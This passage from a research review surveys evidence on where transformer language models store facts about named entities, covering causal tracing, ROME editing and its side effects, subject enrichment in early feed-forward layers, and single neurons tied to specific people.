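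Researchers still disagree about the right unit for locating and editing facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits facts through individual feed-forward neurons and treats the highest-scoring ones as carrying the fact. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models often hold more facts than they have neurons, so a single neuron has to encode several. It recommends replacing neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This argument is stronger for token embeddings, which have fewer coordinates than the model has neurons. Each BERT embedding has 768 coordinates, and the model has 48 times as many feed-forward neurons.

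### Where an edit works and where a fact is

Researchers often test a claim about where a model keeps a fact by editing that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this is a good test. They located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the model's internal vectors. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 92%.
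2. Run it again with random noise added to the token embeddings of the name. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Copy the recorded vectors from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the vectors from certain layers restore the answer, those layers carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit each fact at various layers and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effects. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

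The relationship was barely stronger for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should help most. Across several kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence of where the original fact was. They still think tracing shows where information is present during a run, but that is a different question from where to intervene.

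The experiment compared layers, not coordinates, but the same reasoning applies to SWEA, whose edits to a name's embeddings can succeed regardless of where the model stores the fact.

An edit's side effects may be more informative than its success, because if each fact about a name had its own coordinates, it should be possible to change one and leave the others alone. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested ROME on small models trained only on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what the models had learned. Each fact linked one entity to another through a relation. After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for at least 99% of other facts with the same relation, but for only 17% to 57% of other facts about the same entity.

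Editing a well-connected entity also did more damage in the models whose facts were distributed more like real ones, with a few entities appearing in many facts. Takahashi and colleagues didn't look for separate coordinates, and ROME isn't designed to use them, so these results can't rule them out.

### Where a model adds facts about a name

A coordinate of a token embedding can hold a fact only if the embedding contains that fact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about a subject is present at each stage of the model. They took a vector from the model, scored it against the output vocabulary as if it came from the last layer, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After removing common words, they counted how many of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the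 subject. For "Iron Man", the list from one of GPT-2's later layers included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

In the upper layers, close to 50% of the tokens were related to the subject in this sense. The share was much lower for the token embeddings. Averaging a name's token embeddings gave 4.1% in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, while using only the best token in each name gave 19.3% and 28.6%. Geva and colleagues conclude that token embeddings encode some factual associations, but that other parts of the model supply most of them.

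The comparison probably underestimates somewhat how much the embeddings hold, because reading a vector through the output vocabulary is less accurate in early layers, and an embedding might hold information in a form that only later layers can use. A second experiment avoids much of this problem by measuring the result in an upper layer. When Geva and colleagues removed the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at the last token of the name, the share of related tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Removing attention output in the same way lowered it by less than 30%. This is strong evidence that the early feed-forward blocks add most of what the model later represents about a name.

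GPT-2 splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The token "ro" has the same embedding in every word that contains it, so none of that embedding's coordinates can hold a fact about Mennea alone. The model has to combine the four tokens before it can identify him. The embedding of a one-token name such as "France" could hold more, but it passes through the same early layers.

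After building up the name's vector, the model still has to extract the requested fact. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer had the correct answer as its top token for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for feed-forward blocks. The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feed-forward blocks matter most in GPT-type models, while factual associations in Qwen-type models are concentrated more in attention. In both accounts, factual recall happens mostly after the embedding table, so the embedding seems to trigger facts more than it stores them.

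### Single neurons for a name

The strongest recent evidence for localisation fits this picture. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the prompt asks. They gave the model many prompts about each of 200 well-known names, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". If z is a neuron's activity, measured in standard deviations from its usual level, its score is

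(average of z)² / (standard deviation of z across the prompts)

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt about a given name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the names. For "Barack Obama", most misspellings and variants of the name led to the same neuron, which suggests that it responds to the person rather than to particular tokens.

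Multiplying the Obama neuron's activity by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level on the study's scale, while recall for Trump stayed at 99.6%. For 131 of the 200 names, the top neuron passed a similar test. Multiplying by −3 is harsher than erasure because it reverses and triples the neuron's effect, so it may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on that neuron.

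Yona and colleagues also tried the opposite. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector of many names, and activated the neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% with another name's neuron or with the average vector alone. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which favours the method, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

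A single neuron can therefore be enough to make a model recall facts about a person, though the effects were weaker in the other six models. The neuron gives access to many facts about a name at once, so silencing the Obama neuron would be a poor way to change his birthplace, because the model would also stop recalling his spouse and profession. Yona and colleagues found these neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, where the model has already begun to process the name, and not among the coordinates of its token embeddings.
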